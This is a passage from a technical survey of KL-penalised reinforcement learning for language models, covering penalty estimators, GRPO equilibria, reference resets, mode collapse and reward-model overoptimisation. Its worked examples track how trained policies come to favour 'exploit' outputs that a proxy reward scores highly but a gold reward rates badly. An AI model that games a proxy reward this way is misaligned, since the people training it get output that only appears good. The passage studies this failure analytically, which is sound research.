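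which is the gradient of KL(π_ref ‖ π), the divergence in the opposite direction. This penalty comes entirely from the term that was added to reduce noise. Tang and Munos show that if a program multiplies that term by any constant k, the estimate keeps the right mean, but the penalty in the loss becomes k times as strong. K2 has the opposite combination of properties. Its mean is wrong, but its gradient is K1 ∇log π(y), so K2 in the loss gives the correct KL gradient.

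### Where the reversed penalty comes to rest

On its own, the reversed penalty would also pull the policy back to the reference. Combined with a reward, it leads somewhere else. Tang and Munos give the optimum as

π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (c − r(y))

where the constant c makes the probabilities add up to one and must be larger than the highest reward. The reward no longer enters through an exponential.

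In the three-output model at β = 0.5, the tilted distribution contains 3% exploits and has a mean gold reward of 0.40, while the optimum with the reversed penalty contains 73% exploits and has a mean gold reward of −0.68. At β = 0.2, the exploit share is 59% for the tilted distribution and 89% for the optimum with the reversed penalty.

Making the exploit rarer under the reference policy hardly reduces its share after training. KL(π_ref ‖ π) is an average over samples from the reference policy, which almost never include exploits, so it penalizes making exploits common only through the probability taken from ordinary and good answers. For any β below about 1.8 in this model, the exploit takes a fixed share of the probability however small its reference probability is. At β = 0.5, an exploit a thousand times rarer would still end up with 73% of the probability, whereas the tilted distribution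 would give it about 0.003%.

The difference comes from how strongly each penalty pushes down a sampled output's log probability. With K3 in the loss, the strength is β(1 − π_ref/π), which never exceeds β. With K1 in the reward, it is β log(π/π_ref), which keeps growing as π/π_ref rises. For an exploit that has become a thousand times as common as under the reference policy, the strengths are about β and 6.9β.

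A training run may not reach these optima. With plain gradients and one logit per output, the exploit in the model would still take several hundred time units to dominate at β = 0.5.

### What happened in experiments

Tang and Munos first tested the estimates on a problem with 100 possible outputs and random rewards, for which they could calculate the tilted distribution exactly. Each update used four samples by default. With the correct gradient, the policy moved towards the tilted distribution, but with K1 or K3 in the loss it never got closer than it started. With more samples per update, the K3 policy's distance from the optimum of the reversed penalty kept shrinking, while its distance from the tilted distribution levelled off.

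Even with the correct gradient, the policy stopped getting closer to the target before reaching it. It ended nearer with 16 or 64 samples per update than with four. With a fixed learning rate and small batches, the policy hovers near the optimum because noise in the updates keeps it from settling there.

When Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on MATH, a collection of competition problems, K3 in the loss and the correct gradient gave similar curves of reward against KL divergence. They suggest this happened because the policy stayed close to the reference, where both divergences are about half the variance of the log ratio and therefore nearly equal. To test a case where the policy is far from the reference, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimising the KL divergence between them. The correct token-level gradient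 steadily reduced the divergence, but K3 in the loss made little progress.

The same experiment exposed a separate problem with calculating the penalty token by token and differentiating each token's term on its own, as many programs do. If an unusual opening word leads to text that the reference policy would hardly ever write, this method penalises the later words but not the choice of opening. Divergence fell faster when the gradient included the opening's effect on later penalties. With K3, the gradient of the token-level loss isn't the gradient of any standard divergence between whole outputs, because the loss averages reversed divergences over openings written by the trained policy rather than by the reference policy.

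Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested K1 and K3 each in the reward and in the loss. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH, with β between 0.05 and 1. The middle column of the table follows from the two-part gradient, assuming a policy that treats each output as a unit.

| Estimate and place | Average penalty | Training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | β KL(π ‖ π_ref) | Stable |
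| K1 in the loss | None | Often unstable |
| K3 in the loss | β KL(π_ref ‖ π) | Stable |
| K3 in the reward | β [KL(π ‖ π_ref) − KL(π_ref ‖ π)] | Partial or complete collapse at every β |

Shah and colleagues attribute the collapse in the last row to high bias and variance in the gradient. Judging by the formula, the cause may be more specific. With K3 in the reward, increasing KL(π_ref ‖ π) raises the objective, and this divergence becomes infinite if the policy stops producing something that the reference policy produces. The objective therefore has no maximum, whatever the value of β, and the policy can keep improving its score by dropping outputs. Near the reference policy the two divergences almost cancel, so there is little to stop the policy from starting to drop outputs.

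Of the two stable versions, K1 in the reward did better. At β = 0.05, Qwen's scores were on average 6% higher in relative terms on mathematics and 19% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology questions. Llama's were 16% and 4% higher. Part of this gain could come from the penalty's strength rather than its direction, since the same β restrains the policy by different amounts in the two versions and lower values of β gave better results in both.

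Large training systems often generate samples while the optimiser updates the model, so the samples come from a slightly older policy. None of the four combinations then gives the exact gradient. When Shah and colleagues trained on samples from policies up to 20 updates old, the same two combinations remained stable, but training with no penalty became unstable.

### Where does GRPO come to rest?

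GRPO departs from the tilted distribution in two ways at once, since it usually puts K3 in the loss and also divides rewards by the standard deviation of the group. We can calculate the combined effect for a simple case, with one logit per output, one update per batch and very large groups. Let s be the standard deviation of the reward under the current policy. The policy stops changing when the push from the reward balances the penalty for every output:

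π(y) (r(y) − E[r]) / s = β [π(y) − π_ref(y)]

Solving for π(y) gives the same form as before, with β replaced by βs:

π(y) = βs π_ref(y) / (E[r] + βs − r(y))

Both E[r] and s depend on the policy, so at the resting point they must be the values computed from the resting policy itself. Multiplying every reward by ten also multiplies s by ten, which leaves the resting point unchanged, whereas the tilted distribution would become far more concentrated.

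For right-or-wrong rewards the condition is short. If the reference policy is right with probability A and the trained policy with probability p, then

√(p(1 − p)) = β (p − A)

With β = 0.04 and A = 0.1, the policy settles at 0.13% wrong answers. At that rate, groups of 64 often contain no wrong answer, and accounting for this raises the figure to about 0.5%. The tilted distribution at the same β would give one wrong answer in eight billion.

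This result depends on the direction of the penalty. If the program used the correct KL gradient but still divided only the rewards by s, the effective β would fall to zero as the answers became uniformly correct, and at β = 0.04 training would have no resting point below 100%.

Two outputs with equal reward keep the relative odds they had under π_ref, whether training settles at the tilted distribution or at the resting point of the reversed penalty or this version of GRPO. This equilibrium prediction carries over because the ratio π(y)/π_ref(y) depends only on the output's reward in all three cases. The prediction about rare errors does not carry over, because under the reversed penalty and this version of GRPO, the probability of a high-scoring exploit depends differently on how rare it was under π_ref.

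### Measuring the distance to the target

Even with a correct penalty, the training curves don't show how far the policy is from the tilted distribution. For any policy q, J(q) = β[log Z − KL(q ‖ π_λ)]. J is easy to estimate from samples, but recovering the KL term from it requires log Z, which involves a sum over every possible output. A plateau in J could therefore mean that the policy has reached the tilted distribution or that it has stalled before getting there.

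Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, trap log Z between two bounds. Give each output the weight

w(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / q(y)

The expected weight of an output sampled from q is exactly Z. If we average K sampled weights and take the logarithm, the result is on average below log Z, because the logarithm is concave. With K = 1, its mean is log Z − KL(q ‖ π_λ), which equals J(q)/β. As K increases, the mean rises towards log Z.

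The upper bound is calculated by replacing one of the K samples with an exact sample from the target. On average, the logarithm of the average weight then exceeds log Z, by KL(π_λ ‖ q) when K = 1, and falls towards log Z as K grows. When the two bounds are close, log Z is known well enough to calculate the divergence between policy and target in both directions.

Zhao and colleagues tighten the bounds by training a function, called a twist, to predict from an unfinished text how well the finished one will score. The program drops unfinished texts with low predicted scores and copies those with high ones.

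They applied the method to small models. TinyStories-33M wrote toxic stories and filled in 15 missing tokens before a given ending, and GPT-2 Medium wrote one-star reviews. In each case the target was the reference policy reweighted by the probability of the desired label or ending, which is a tilted distribution with β = 1 and the logarithm of that probability as the reward. Each cell below lists KL(q ‖ π_λ) and then KL(π_λ ‖ q), both in nats.

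| Method | Toxic stories | One-star reviews | Infilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.98 / 1.32 | 1.04 / 0.87 | 19.4 / 14.1 |
| Distributional policy gradient | 1.09 / 1.12 | 0.72 / 0.57 | 13.3 / 4.9 |
| Twists, trained contrastively | 1.11 / 1.07 | 0.55 / 0.47 | 23.9 / 8.9 |

PPO with a KL penalty minimises KL(policy ‖ target), where the target is the tilted distribution. The distributional policy gradient minimises KL(target ‖ policy) by training on samples from the target, or on reweighted samples that approximate them. Contrastive training of twist functions raises the value they predict for samples from the target and lowers the value they predict for the model's own samples.

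None of the methods reached its target. For scale, a policy that reproduced 37% of a target perfectly and never produced the rest would have a first number of 1. PPO came closest on toxic stories by its own measure, but on infilling its second number was nearly three times that of the distributional policy gradient. A typical target output for infilling was about a million times less likely under the PPO policy than under the target, compared with about 130 times for the distributional policy gradient. The distributional policy gradient had an advantage on infilling because exact samples from the target were available for training.

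These numbers show that policy-gradient training can stop well short of the tilted distribution even at a mild β. They don't show whether this happened because the policy needed more updates or because its network couldn't represent the target. They also come from short texts and models far smaller than those in current use.

Extending the measurement to large models is hard because the upper bound requires an exact sample from the target. One way is to draw outputs from the reference policy and keep each with probability proportional to exp(r/β). In the three-output model at β = 0.2, this keeps only about one draw in 600. With a learned reward, the method also requires the highest score any text can get, which is unknown.

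We can still compare two runs without knowing log Z, because it cancels when we subtract one value of J from the other. If two policies share a reference, a reward and β = 0.04, and one has a J that is 0.1 lower, that policy is 2.5 nats further from the tilted distribution. It is therefore at least 2.5 nats away, and more if the better policy is not at the tilted distribution itself.

### When β changes during training

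Some programs adjust β as they go, raising it when the divergence from the reference policy is above a chosen level and lowering it when the divergence is below. Under an exact natural gradient, such adjustments do not push the policy out of the tilted family. The earlier equation for the logits still holds with a changing β, and it gives

dλ/dt = 1 − β(t) λ

where λ is the policy's current strength. If the adjustments settle down, the policy comes to rest at the tilted distribution with the chosen divergence, as interchangeability of penalty and stopping predicts. Before that, λ lags behind its target of 1/β(t). It closes the gap at rate β, so catching up takes around 1/β time units, and the lower β gets, the slower the policy follows.

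### Resetting the reference policy

If the current policy becomes the new reference after each round, the strengths of the rounds add up, so i rounds with the same penalty coefficient β should end at a strength of i/β if each reaches equilibrium. Keeping the original reference and lowering the coefficient to β/i in round i gives the same series of tilted distributions. If training history didn't matter, the two procedures should give the same gold reward.

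Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) compared these methods in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, using models that summarised Reddit posts. A larger reward model, the gold model, labelled the comparisons used to train the proxy and then judged the results. With the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, the falling schedule did clearly better than a constant β, and resets every 200 steps did better still.

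They also compared resets at β = 0.3 with a constant β of 0.06, which is nearly the same nominal strength after five or six rounds. By step 1,200 the proxy rewards were similar, but the gold reward was considerably higher with resets. Two tilted distributions with the same reference, proxy and mean proxy reward must have the same λ, and therefore the same gold reward. Since the gold rewards differed so much, at least one run had probably left the tilted family.

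Incomplete rounds alone can't explain this. Under the natural gradient, λ does rise faster with resets than with the falling schedule, because round i closes its gap at rate β instead of β/i. If every round lasts 2/β time units, λ reaches 4.3/β after five rounds with resets and 3.6/β with the schedule, both short of the nominal 5/β. But the policy stays in the tilted family in both cases, so the two methods would still give the same gold reward at the same proxy reward.

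The form of the penalty is another possible reason. Ackermann and colleagues put the penalty in the loss and used the standard estimate from TRL, an open-source training library that Tang and Munos list among the projects their criticism may affect. If that estimate was K3, the two procedures never had the same optimum, because the strengths of successive rounds add up only when the reward enters through an exponential. In the three-output model with the reversed penalty, resets do worse: three rounds at β = 0.5 end with 98% exploits, compared with 91% for a single run at one third of that β. The reversed penalty could therefore explain why the results differ but not, by itself, why resets did better for Ackermann and colleagues.

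Ackermann and colleagues instead argue that each reset keeps the policy near a region where the reward model was accurate at the end of the last round, whereas lowering β while keeping the original reference does not. They also argue that long rounds lead to such regions because the gradient keeps shrinking after the reward levels off. Consistent with this, longer rounds gave a better trade-off between gold reward and KL divergence.

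The size of the effect varied by model and task. The table gives win rates against reference answers, with β tuned separately for each method.

| Task and model | Fixed reference | Resets |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |
| Instructions, Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.9% | 17.4% |
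| Instructions, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 27.6% | 27.1% |
| Instructions, Qwen 2.5 3B | 52.8% | 49.2% |

On AlpacaFarm, the instruction-following dataset in the last three rows, GPT-4.1 Nano was the judge and resets brought no consistent benefit. Training history clearly affected the result in some of these runs, but resets do not reliably raise the gold reward.

### Retraining the reward model

Developers can retrain the reward model on new comparisons of the current policy's outputs to keep it accurate as the policy changes, although Ackermann and colleagues note that this can be costly. Retraining replaces the target distribution, and whether the old reward model's errors carry over to the new target depends on the reference policy.

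If the reference stays fixed, the new target is π_ref(y) exp(r_new(y)/β). The old reward has disappeared from the formula, and a policy that reaches the new equilibrium keeps no trace of the old errors. If the developer also resets the reference after each round, the target after K rounds is

π_ref(y) exp([r₁(y) + … + r_K(y)]/β)

and every earlier reward model still counts. An error that all K models share grows K times as large in the exponent, just as the true differences in quality do. Errors that are independent from one model to the next grow only as √K, so they partly average out.

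The new reward also depends on the policy's earlier outputs, because the new comparisons are drawn from them. If one run finds an exploit, its developers can label it and correct the reward. A run that never samples the exploit gets a reward model that still scores it too highly, and so has a different target. Independence from history holds only for a fixed sequence of rewards, and here the sequence depends partly on the history.

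### How slowly must the target change?

Physicists have studied a version of this problem in which someone changes the temperature or the forces on a system over time. If the change is slow enough, the system stays close to equilibrium throughout. Faster changes cost additional work, which depends on the path. Adamczyk, Rojas and Kulkarni (2026), in *Thermodynamics of Reinforcement Learning Curricula*, apply the theory to agents whose reward or temperature changes during training. For a single changing quantity, such as the inverse temperature λ, the extra cost is approximately

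∫ ζ(λ) (dλ/dt)² dt

Here ζ is a friction coefficient. When temperature is the parameter being changed, ζ is the sum of the correlations between the agent's reward at one moment and at later moments, so friction is high when reward fluctuations are large or long-lasting. Taking twice as long over the same path halves the dissipation. For a fixed total time, the schedule with the least dissipation moves at a speed proportional to 1/√ζ, so it slows down where friction is high.

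The approximation holds only if the target changes slowly compared with the time it takes for the agent's behaviour to become independent of its earlier states. In a small grid world with two competing goals, friction peaked where the goals were equally valuable, and the best path between two tasks went around that point. On Humanoid-v5, a simulated walking robot, a temperature schedule based on the formula outperformed the usual automatic adjustment, and its results varied less between runs. Adamczyk and colleagues did not test language models.

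Separate answers to a prompt are independent samples, so in fine-tuning the sum of correlations reduces to the variance of the reward, and the delay comes from the optimiser. With the natural gradient, if 1/β rises from zero at a steady rate v, then λ is always 1/(1 + v) of its target, so a policy following a schedule with v = 0.1 stays 9% behind. The policy's KL divergence from the target is about half the variance of the reward times the squared gap in λ. In the three-output model, the variance is 0.09 at the start and peaks at 0.38 near λ = 3.4, where the exploit's probability is catching up with the good answer's. The most efficient schedule would pass that point at half its initial speed.

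The plain gradient needs a much slower schedule to follow the tilted distribution closely, because the exploit needs about 600 time units to take over at β = 0.2. A run that lowers β to 0.2 and stops after 100 time units would end before the exploit takes over, with a gold reward of around 0.9. A run with a slow enough schedule would end with a gold reward of −0.19.

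## Why do trained policies lose variety that the tilted distribution would keep?

Under the tilted distribution, two answers with equal rewards keep their original odds relative to each other. Real training often eliminates one of them. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to produce a random integer that was either 1 or 2. A correctly formatted 1 or 2 earned a reward of 1, and anything else earned 0. Across several values of β and several random seeds, all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty ended with the model giving a single answer. Most of these runs settled on 1, which the model had favoured before training, and the rest settled on 2. Researchers call this mode collapse, where a mode is an output or group of outputs with high probability.

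Under right-or-wrong rewards, the tilted distribution multiplies the probability of every correct answer by e^λ/Z, which is above 1 for any positive λ, so every correct answer gains probability at the expense of wrong ones. If a correct answer becomes rarer during training, the policy is not at the tilted distribution for any β. The runs that settled on 2 fail this test because they lost 1, which was more common at the start. A run that settled on 1 also fails, unless 2 was already very rare.

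GX-Chen and colleagues blame such collapses on the target, while Dymetman blames mainly the limits of the network. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, blame how the update treats answers that are already common.

### A target with one dominant answer

Perfect training can also produce a policy with little variety. With β at 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds in favour of the higher-scoring answer by about 10⁴³. In one of their simulations, two good answers have rewards of 0.75 and 1.0, and the reference policy makes the lower-scoring one 6.7 times as likely. The tilted distribution makes them equally likely at β = 0.13. The lower-scoring answer has less than 10% of their combined probability once β falls below 0.06, and about one part in ten billion at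 β = 0.01. A higher β keeps both answers but also gives bad answers more probability.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes the opposite, that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because the optimal policy gives every output a nonzero probability if the reference policy does. This is true, but a nonzero probability can be too small for developers to ever see the output in practice, such as 10⁻⁴³.

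A concentrated target explains the loss of variety well when a learned reward model gives equally good answers slightly different scores. It explains much less when a checker gives those answers equal rewards. GX-Chen and colleagues call a target multimodal only if all high-reward outputs have high probability, so a target fails their definition if it simply leaves a rare correct answer rare. In another simulation, they started a policy with equal probabilities for 100 outputs, and two equally rewarded answers ended at odds of 15 to 1, the same as in the reference distribution.

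### When the network cannot represent the target

Suppose a target gives half its probability to each of two very different kinds of answer, and a policy reproduces one kind perfectly but never gives the other. The reverse KL, KL(policy ‖ target), is only log 2, or 0.69 nats. The forward KL, KL(target ‖ policy), is infinite because the policy gives zero probability to answers that make up half of the target. Textbooks therefore describe the reverse KL as mode-seeking and the forward KL as mass-covering. Maximising J minimises the reverse KL to the tilted distribution, so mode-seeking is an obvious candidate explanation for the lost variety.

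However, the reverse and forward KL divergences are both zero only when the policy matches the target, so a policy that can match the target cannot lower either one by dropping an answer. GX-Chen and colleagues illustrate this by fitting a target with several peaks. A single normal curve covered one peak under the reverse KL and spread out under the forward KL. A distribution with a separate probability for every outcome reproduced the peaks under both.

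Replacing the penalty KL(π ‖ π_ref) with KL(π_ref ‖ π) changes the target. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that the resulting gradient is not, in general, the gradient of a forward KL to any fixed target, so reversing the penalty does not guarantee mass-covering behaviour.

Dymetman's argument concerns networks that cannot match the target. For two policies q and π with success rates μ_q and μ_π under a right-or-wrong checker,

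J(q) − J(π) = [μ_q − μ_π] − β [KL(q ‖ π_ref) − KL(π ‖ π_ref)]

As β falls, the difference in success rate decides which policy has the higher J, however much variety the more accurate one has lost.

In his five-output example, one candidate policy gives the outputs probabilities of about 0.19, 0.41, 0.33, 0.03 and 0.04. It is right 93% of the time and keeps the correct outputs in their original proportions. Another gives them probabilities of 0.05, 0.05, 0.88, 0.01 and 0.01. It is right 98% of the time but almost always produces the third output. From these numbers, the concentrated policy has the higher J when β is below about 0.064. At β = 0.04, its J is 0.93, compared with 0.91 for the varied policy. The tilted distribution would reach 0.97, so the choice between the two candidates matters only if the network can't represent anything better.

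Dymetman argues that language models are often in this position. Memorising one correct sequence is easy because the network only has to make one token likely at each step. But reproducing the filtered model can require coordinated changes wherever texts branch, and for some simple checkers no standard language model can do it exactly.

He tests the idea on sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, where a sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match. Nine of the 27 sequences are correct, and the reference policy produces a correct sequence about 35% of the time. The trained policy's distribution over the last token depends only on the middle token, not the first. He trains it with exact gradients, starting from the reference policy.

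| λ | Entropy (nats) | Most likely sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.52 | 000 (37%) |
| 5 | 1.10 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 10 | 0.22 | 000 (97%) |
| 100 | 0.04 | 000 (99.6%) |

The filtered model has an entropy of about 2.0. The pattern was the same for eight random reference policies. A network limited to the same restricted family has to give up either accuracy or variety. The policy in that family with the smallest forward KL from the filtered model keeps far more variety, but it is right only 39% of the time.

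The limitation doesn't explain the whole collapse. By copying the previous token, the restricted policy can write 000, 111 and 222 in any proportions and always be right. If it writes them in their reference proportions, it has a higher J at every β than a policy that writes only 000, because both are always right and the first is closer to the reference policy. The network's limits can explain the loss of six correct sequences, but the loss of 111 and 222 must come from the optimisation. Dymetman reports that a network able to represent the target also collapsed at large λ, and that starting it from a solution at moderate λ greatly reduced the problem. If the starting point matters when the target and the network stay the same, the path of training causes some of the loss.

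### How common answers pull ahead

Sinha and colleagues study that path, using the plain policy gradient with one logit per outcome. For any two outcomes a and b, they derive

d log(π_a/π_b)/dt = π_a A_a − π_b A_b

where A is the outcome's reward minus the current mean. If a and b have the same positive advantage, the more common one gains on the other. The natural gradient has no such effect, since it moves both logits at the same rate.

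The checker accepts both a short proof and a long one. If the reference policy writes the short proof 30% of the time, the long one 10% and a wrong answer otherwise, solving the plain-gradient equations gives these results.

| Correct answers | Short-to-long odds, plain gradient | Long proof, plain gradient | Long proof, tilted distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (start) | 3 to 1 | 10% | 10% |
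| 90% | 8 to 1 | 10% | 22.5% |
| 99% | 24 to 1 | 4% | 24.8% |
| 99.9% | 74 to 1 | 1.3% | 25% |

This example has no noise, and the target treats the two proofs equally. The long proof almost disappears because the update has amplified a modest initial difference between them.

Sinha and colleagues go further, claiming that the ratio grows exponentially and that collapse is inevitable, even with equal rewards. The example doesn't support exponential growth, because the advantage of a correct answer equals the remaining share of wrong answers, so the effect weakens as the policy improves. Late in training, the odds grow only with the square root of time.

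They also say that a KL penalty doesn't change the equation, but the equation contains no penalty term. A penalty adds a term that pulls the odds back towards their reference value, but the pull is weak because the plain gradient multiplies it by the probability of the rare answer. With β = 0.04, odds of 24 to 1 and no wrong answers left, it reduces the log-odds by about 0.006 per unit of time, so undoing the loss of variety would take hundreds of units.

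Sampling noise can determine which answer a policy settles on. With exact gradients, two equally likely correct answers would stay equally likely. A real batch might contain more of one, which raises its probability and makes it more common in later batches. In GRPO this drift stops once every answer in every group is correct, because all advantages are then zero, but one answer may have disappeared by then. This noise could explain why some runs in the integer experiment settled on 2. Neither the target distribution nor exact gradients starting from a preference for 1 would produce that result.

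Sinha and colleagues tested GRPO with an entropy bonus on a grid with two destinations of equal reward, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. The policy found both early on but ended up going to the one with 35 paths nearly 100% of the time. Insufficient exploration can't explain that result, because the policy had already visited the other destination.

### Falling entropy and falling coverage

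Developers often watch for collapse by tracking entropy, which is high when probability is spread over many options. In *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) work out how one update changes the entropy H of the next-token distribution. Raising the logit of a single token with probability p lowers the entropy if p is above e^(−H) and raises it if p is below. At an entropy of 1 nat, the threshold is about 37%, so rewarding a 50% token narrows the distribution and rewarding a 10% token widens it.

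A GRPO update also moves the logits of tokens that were not sampled, so the relevant comparison is with an average. Define S = p(H + log p) for each token. To first order, an update of size α on a sampled token changes the entropy by

−α (S − E[S])

where E[S] is the average under the policy, and α is the learning rate times the advantage. Averaged over many samples, the change is minus the learning rate times the covariance between advantage and S. Entropy therefore falls when the tokens that earn high rewards are mostly tokens the model already favours. If rewards had nothing to do with a token's probability, the first-order changes would cancel.

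Wang and colleagues confirmed the direction of the effect by removing some updates. Entropy fell when they kept only rewarded tokens with positive S and rose when they kept only those with negative S. The results reversed for penalised tokens.

Entropy can fall during training without any loss of useful variety. In the five-output example, it drops from 1.57 nats under the reference policy to 1.05 under the filtered model, entirely because filtering removes the wrong answers. The three correct outputs keep the same proportions relative to one another.

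It is more informative to compare single-sample accuracy with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. Dymetman cites several studies in which training raised single-sample accuracy but reduced pass@k at large k, sometimes to below its level before training. The tilted distribution cannot push pass@k below that level under the checker used in training, because it raises the success rate on every prompt. The plain gradient cannot do so either if it uses exact averages and separate logits for each prompt. A fall below the starting model therefore points to sampling noise or to shared parameters, which can let learning on one problem suppress a rare correct answer to another.

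Coverage doesn't always fall. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on mathematics without a KL penalty. They also tested a version of GRPO that skips updates on tokens with an unusually large effect on entropy. Each cell in the table gives the average accuracy, then pass@32 for the AIME competition problems or pass@8 for 500 problems held out from the training set, all as percentages.

| Model and test | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with entropy clipping |
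|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, AIME 2024 | 11.4 / 36.7 | 16.9 / 50.0 | 19.7 / 56.7 |
| 7B, AIME 2025 | 6.7 / 33.3 | 15.4 / 50.0 | 16.4 / 53.3 |
| 7B, held-out problems | 31.6 / 70.2 | 48.0 / 76.8 | 49.7 / 80.2 |
| 14B, held-out problems | 40.2 / 74.7 | 53.0 / 84.0 | 60.4 / 85.6 |

Ordinary GRPO improved both measures in every row, and clipping improved them further. Each AIME test has only 30 problems, so a gain of 3.3 points is a single problem. The held-out set is better evidence. These results contradict any claim that reinforcement learning must reduce coverage, at least for these values of k. They don't show that the policies kept their variety among correct answers, because a policy that always wrote the same correct proof would also have a pass@k of 100%.

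### What the remedies changed

Sinha and colleagues propose inverse-probability scaling, which divides an outcome's reward by its current probability before the update. With one logit per outcome, the logit of outcome a then changes at the rate r_a − π_a Σ r_b. Outcomes no longer gain from being common, and the policy stops changing when each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward. In practice, the program estimates each outcome's probability from its frequency in the GRPO group, with a minimum value to prevent extreme weights.

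The experiment used HypoSpace, a benchmark of puzzles with many valid solutions. It measured the percentage of all valid solutions that appeared among the trained model's samples. All the methods had a KL penalty.

| Method | Causal graphs | 3D structures | Boolean programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 16.0% | 31.6% | 9.5% |
| FlowRL | 12.8% | 26.9% | 10.7% |
| GRPO with inverse-probability scaling | 43.9% | 90.0% | 60.7% |

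The differences are large, though the 43.9% came from the best of 15 combinations of group size and minimum probability. The others ranged from 17.6% to 42.2%, all above ordinary GRPO. FlowRL, a distribution-matching method, is designed to make the probabilities of outcomes follow their rewards, so its poor results show that a diverse target is not enough if training doesn't reach it.

The evidence from drug design is less convincing. On the SYNTH task, Sinha and colleagues found 1,580 distinct molecules scoring above 0.85 with their method, compared with 418 for the standard method, REINVENT. But GX-Chen and colleagues report 1,614 for REINVENT on a task with the same name and threshold. The two set-ups may differ, but the size of the improvement clearly depends on how strong the baseline is.

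Scaling also requires recognising when two texts express the same outcome, which is straightforward for a causal graph but hard for an essay. If the program treats every text as a separate outcome, all the texts in a group have the same estimated frequency. Their rewards then grow by the same factor, which GRPO cancels when it divides by the standard deviation.

GX-Chen and colleagues change the target instead. Their method, mode-anchored reward augmentation (MARA), picks the good answer z that the reference policy makes most likely and gives every other answer y above a quality threshold the reward

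r(z) + β log [π_ref(z)/π_ref(y)]

The logarithm cancels the reference odds, so all good answers are equally likely under the new tilted distribution. For the two proofs at β = 0.04, the long one would receive an extra 0.044 of reward. In the integer experiment, many MARA runs produced 1 and 2 about equally often while matching the accuracy of ordinary training. This result is the best evidence that the target matters in practice, because MARA uses the same update rule as ordinary training. It doesn't explain why ordinary runs moved away from their own target.

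Another approach is to train with a forward KL, which penalises a policy heavily for dropping correct answers. The forward KL is usually finite, whereas the reverse KL to the filtered model is infinite for any policy that sometimes gives a wrong answer. Dymetman describes experiments from his work with Kruszewski and others that used a family of divergences between the two. Moving towards the forward KL improved diversity but reduced precision, the same trade-off as in his three-token example.

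### Which answers survive

Loss of variety affects overoptimisation because a proxy can give the same score to answers of very different quality. The checker in the earlier example accepts both proofs, but suppose the long one is flawed, with a gold reward of −1, and the short one is sound, with a gold reward of 1.

| Policy | Proxy reward | Gold reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both proofs in their original proportions | 1 | 0.5 | 0.92 |
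| Only the sound proof | 1 | 1 | 1.20 |
| Only the flawed proof | 1 | −1 | 2.30 |

The equilibrium calculation gives a gold reward of 0.5, but a collapsed policy with the same proxy reward can do much better or much worse. The plain gradient favours whichever proof was more common at the start, which here is the sound one. When different prompts collapse independently, the gains and losses in gold reward partly cancel in the average. They don't cancel if shared parameters make the model adopt the same style of answer everywhere, so two runs with the same proxy reward could then have very different gold rewards.

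Restoring variety can also bring back errors. In the three-output model, inverse-probability scaling would settle at one third good answers and two thirds exploits, with a gold reward of −0.33, however rare the exploit was under the reference policy. The result also depends on the proxy reward's zero point. Adding 1 to every proxy reward would leave the tilted distribution unchanged but raise the scaled policy's gold reward to −0.17.

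MARA with a threshold of 1 would make the good answer and the exploit equally likely, so the gold reward would be zero at every β. This is better than the tilted distribution's −0.19 at β = 0.2 but worse than its 0.40 at β = 0.5. Equalising high-scoring answers helps when exploits would otherwise dominate, but hurts when the reference policy still keeps exploits rare.

GX-Chen and colleagues have some evidence from a real reward model. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on chat prompts, then used a different reward model to score its responses to a separate set of creative prompts, as a rough check on the training reward.

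| Method | Training reward | Other reward model | Distinct kinds of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.94 | 1.17 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 3.88 |
| MARA, usual penalty | 15.42 | 1.45 | 4.14 |
| MARA, penalty KL(π_ref ‖ π) | 15.33 | 1.60 | 4.62 |

RLOO had the highest training reward, but both versions of MARA scored higher than RLOO under the other reward model. The standard errors on those scores are about 0.1, so only the version with the reversed penalty is clearly ahead. Neither version had much higher semantic diversity than RLOO, meaning how far apart the answers are in meaning, and all four trained models had less of it than the original model.

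## Do measured overoptimisation curves match the equilibrium predictions?

An experiment has to record both proxy and gold rewards to test the equilibrium predictions, because policies with similar proxy rewards can have very different gold rewards. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reported the first large set of these experiments, and much later work copies their design.

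Human ratings would have cost too much for so many measurements, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters took the place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher. Gao and colleagues used these labels to train proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy in two ways. One was PPO, without a KL penalty in most runs. The other was best-of-n, which draws n outputs from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Best-of-n changes no parameters, and its KL divergence follows from n alone:

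KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

This is 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and 10 nats for n = 60,000.

With both methods the gold reward rose and then fell, as the turning-point prediction allows. Writing d for √KL and measuring the gold reward R from its starting value, Gao and colleagues fitted

R = d(a − b log d) for reinforcement learning

R = d(a − b d) for best-of-n

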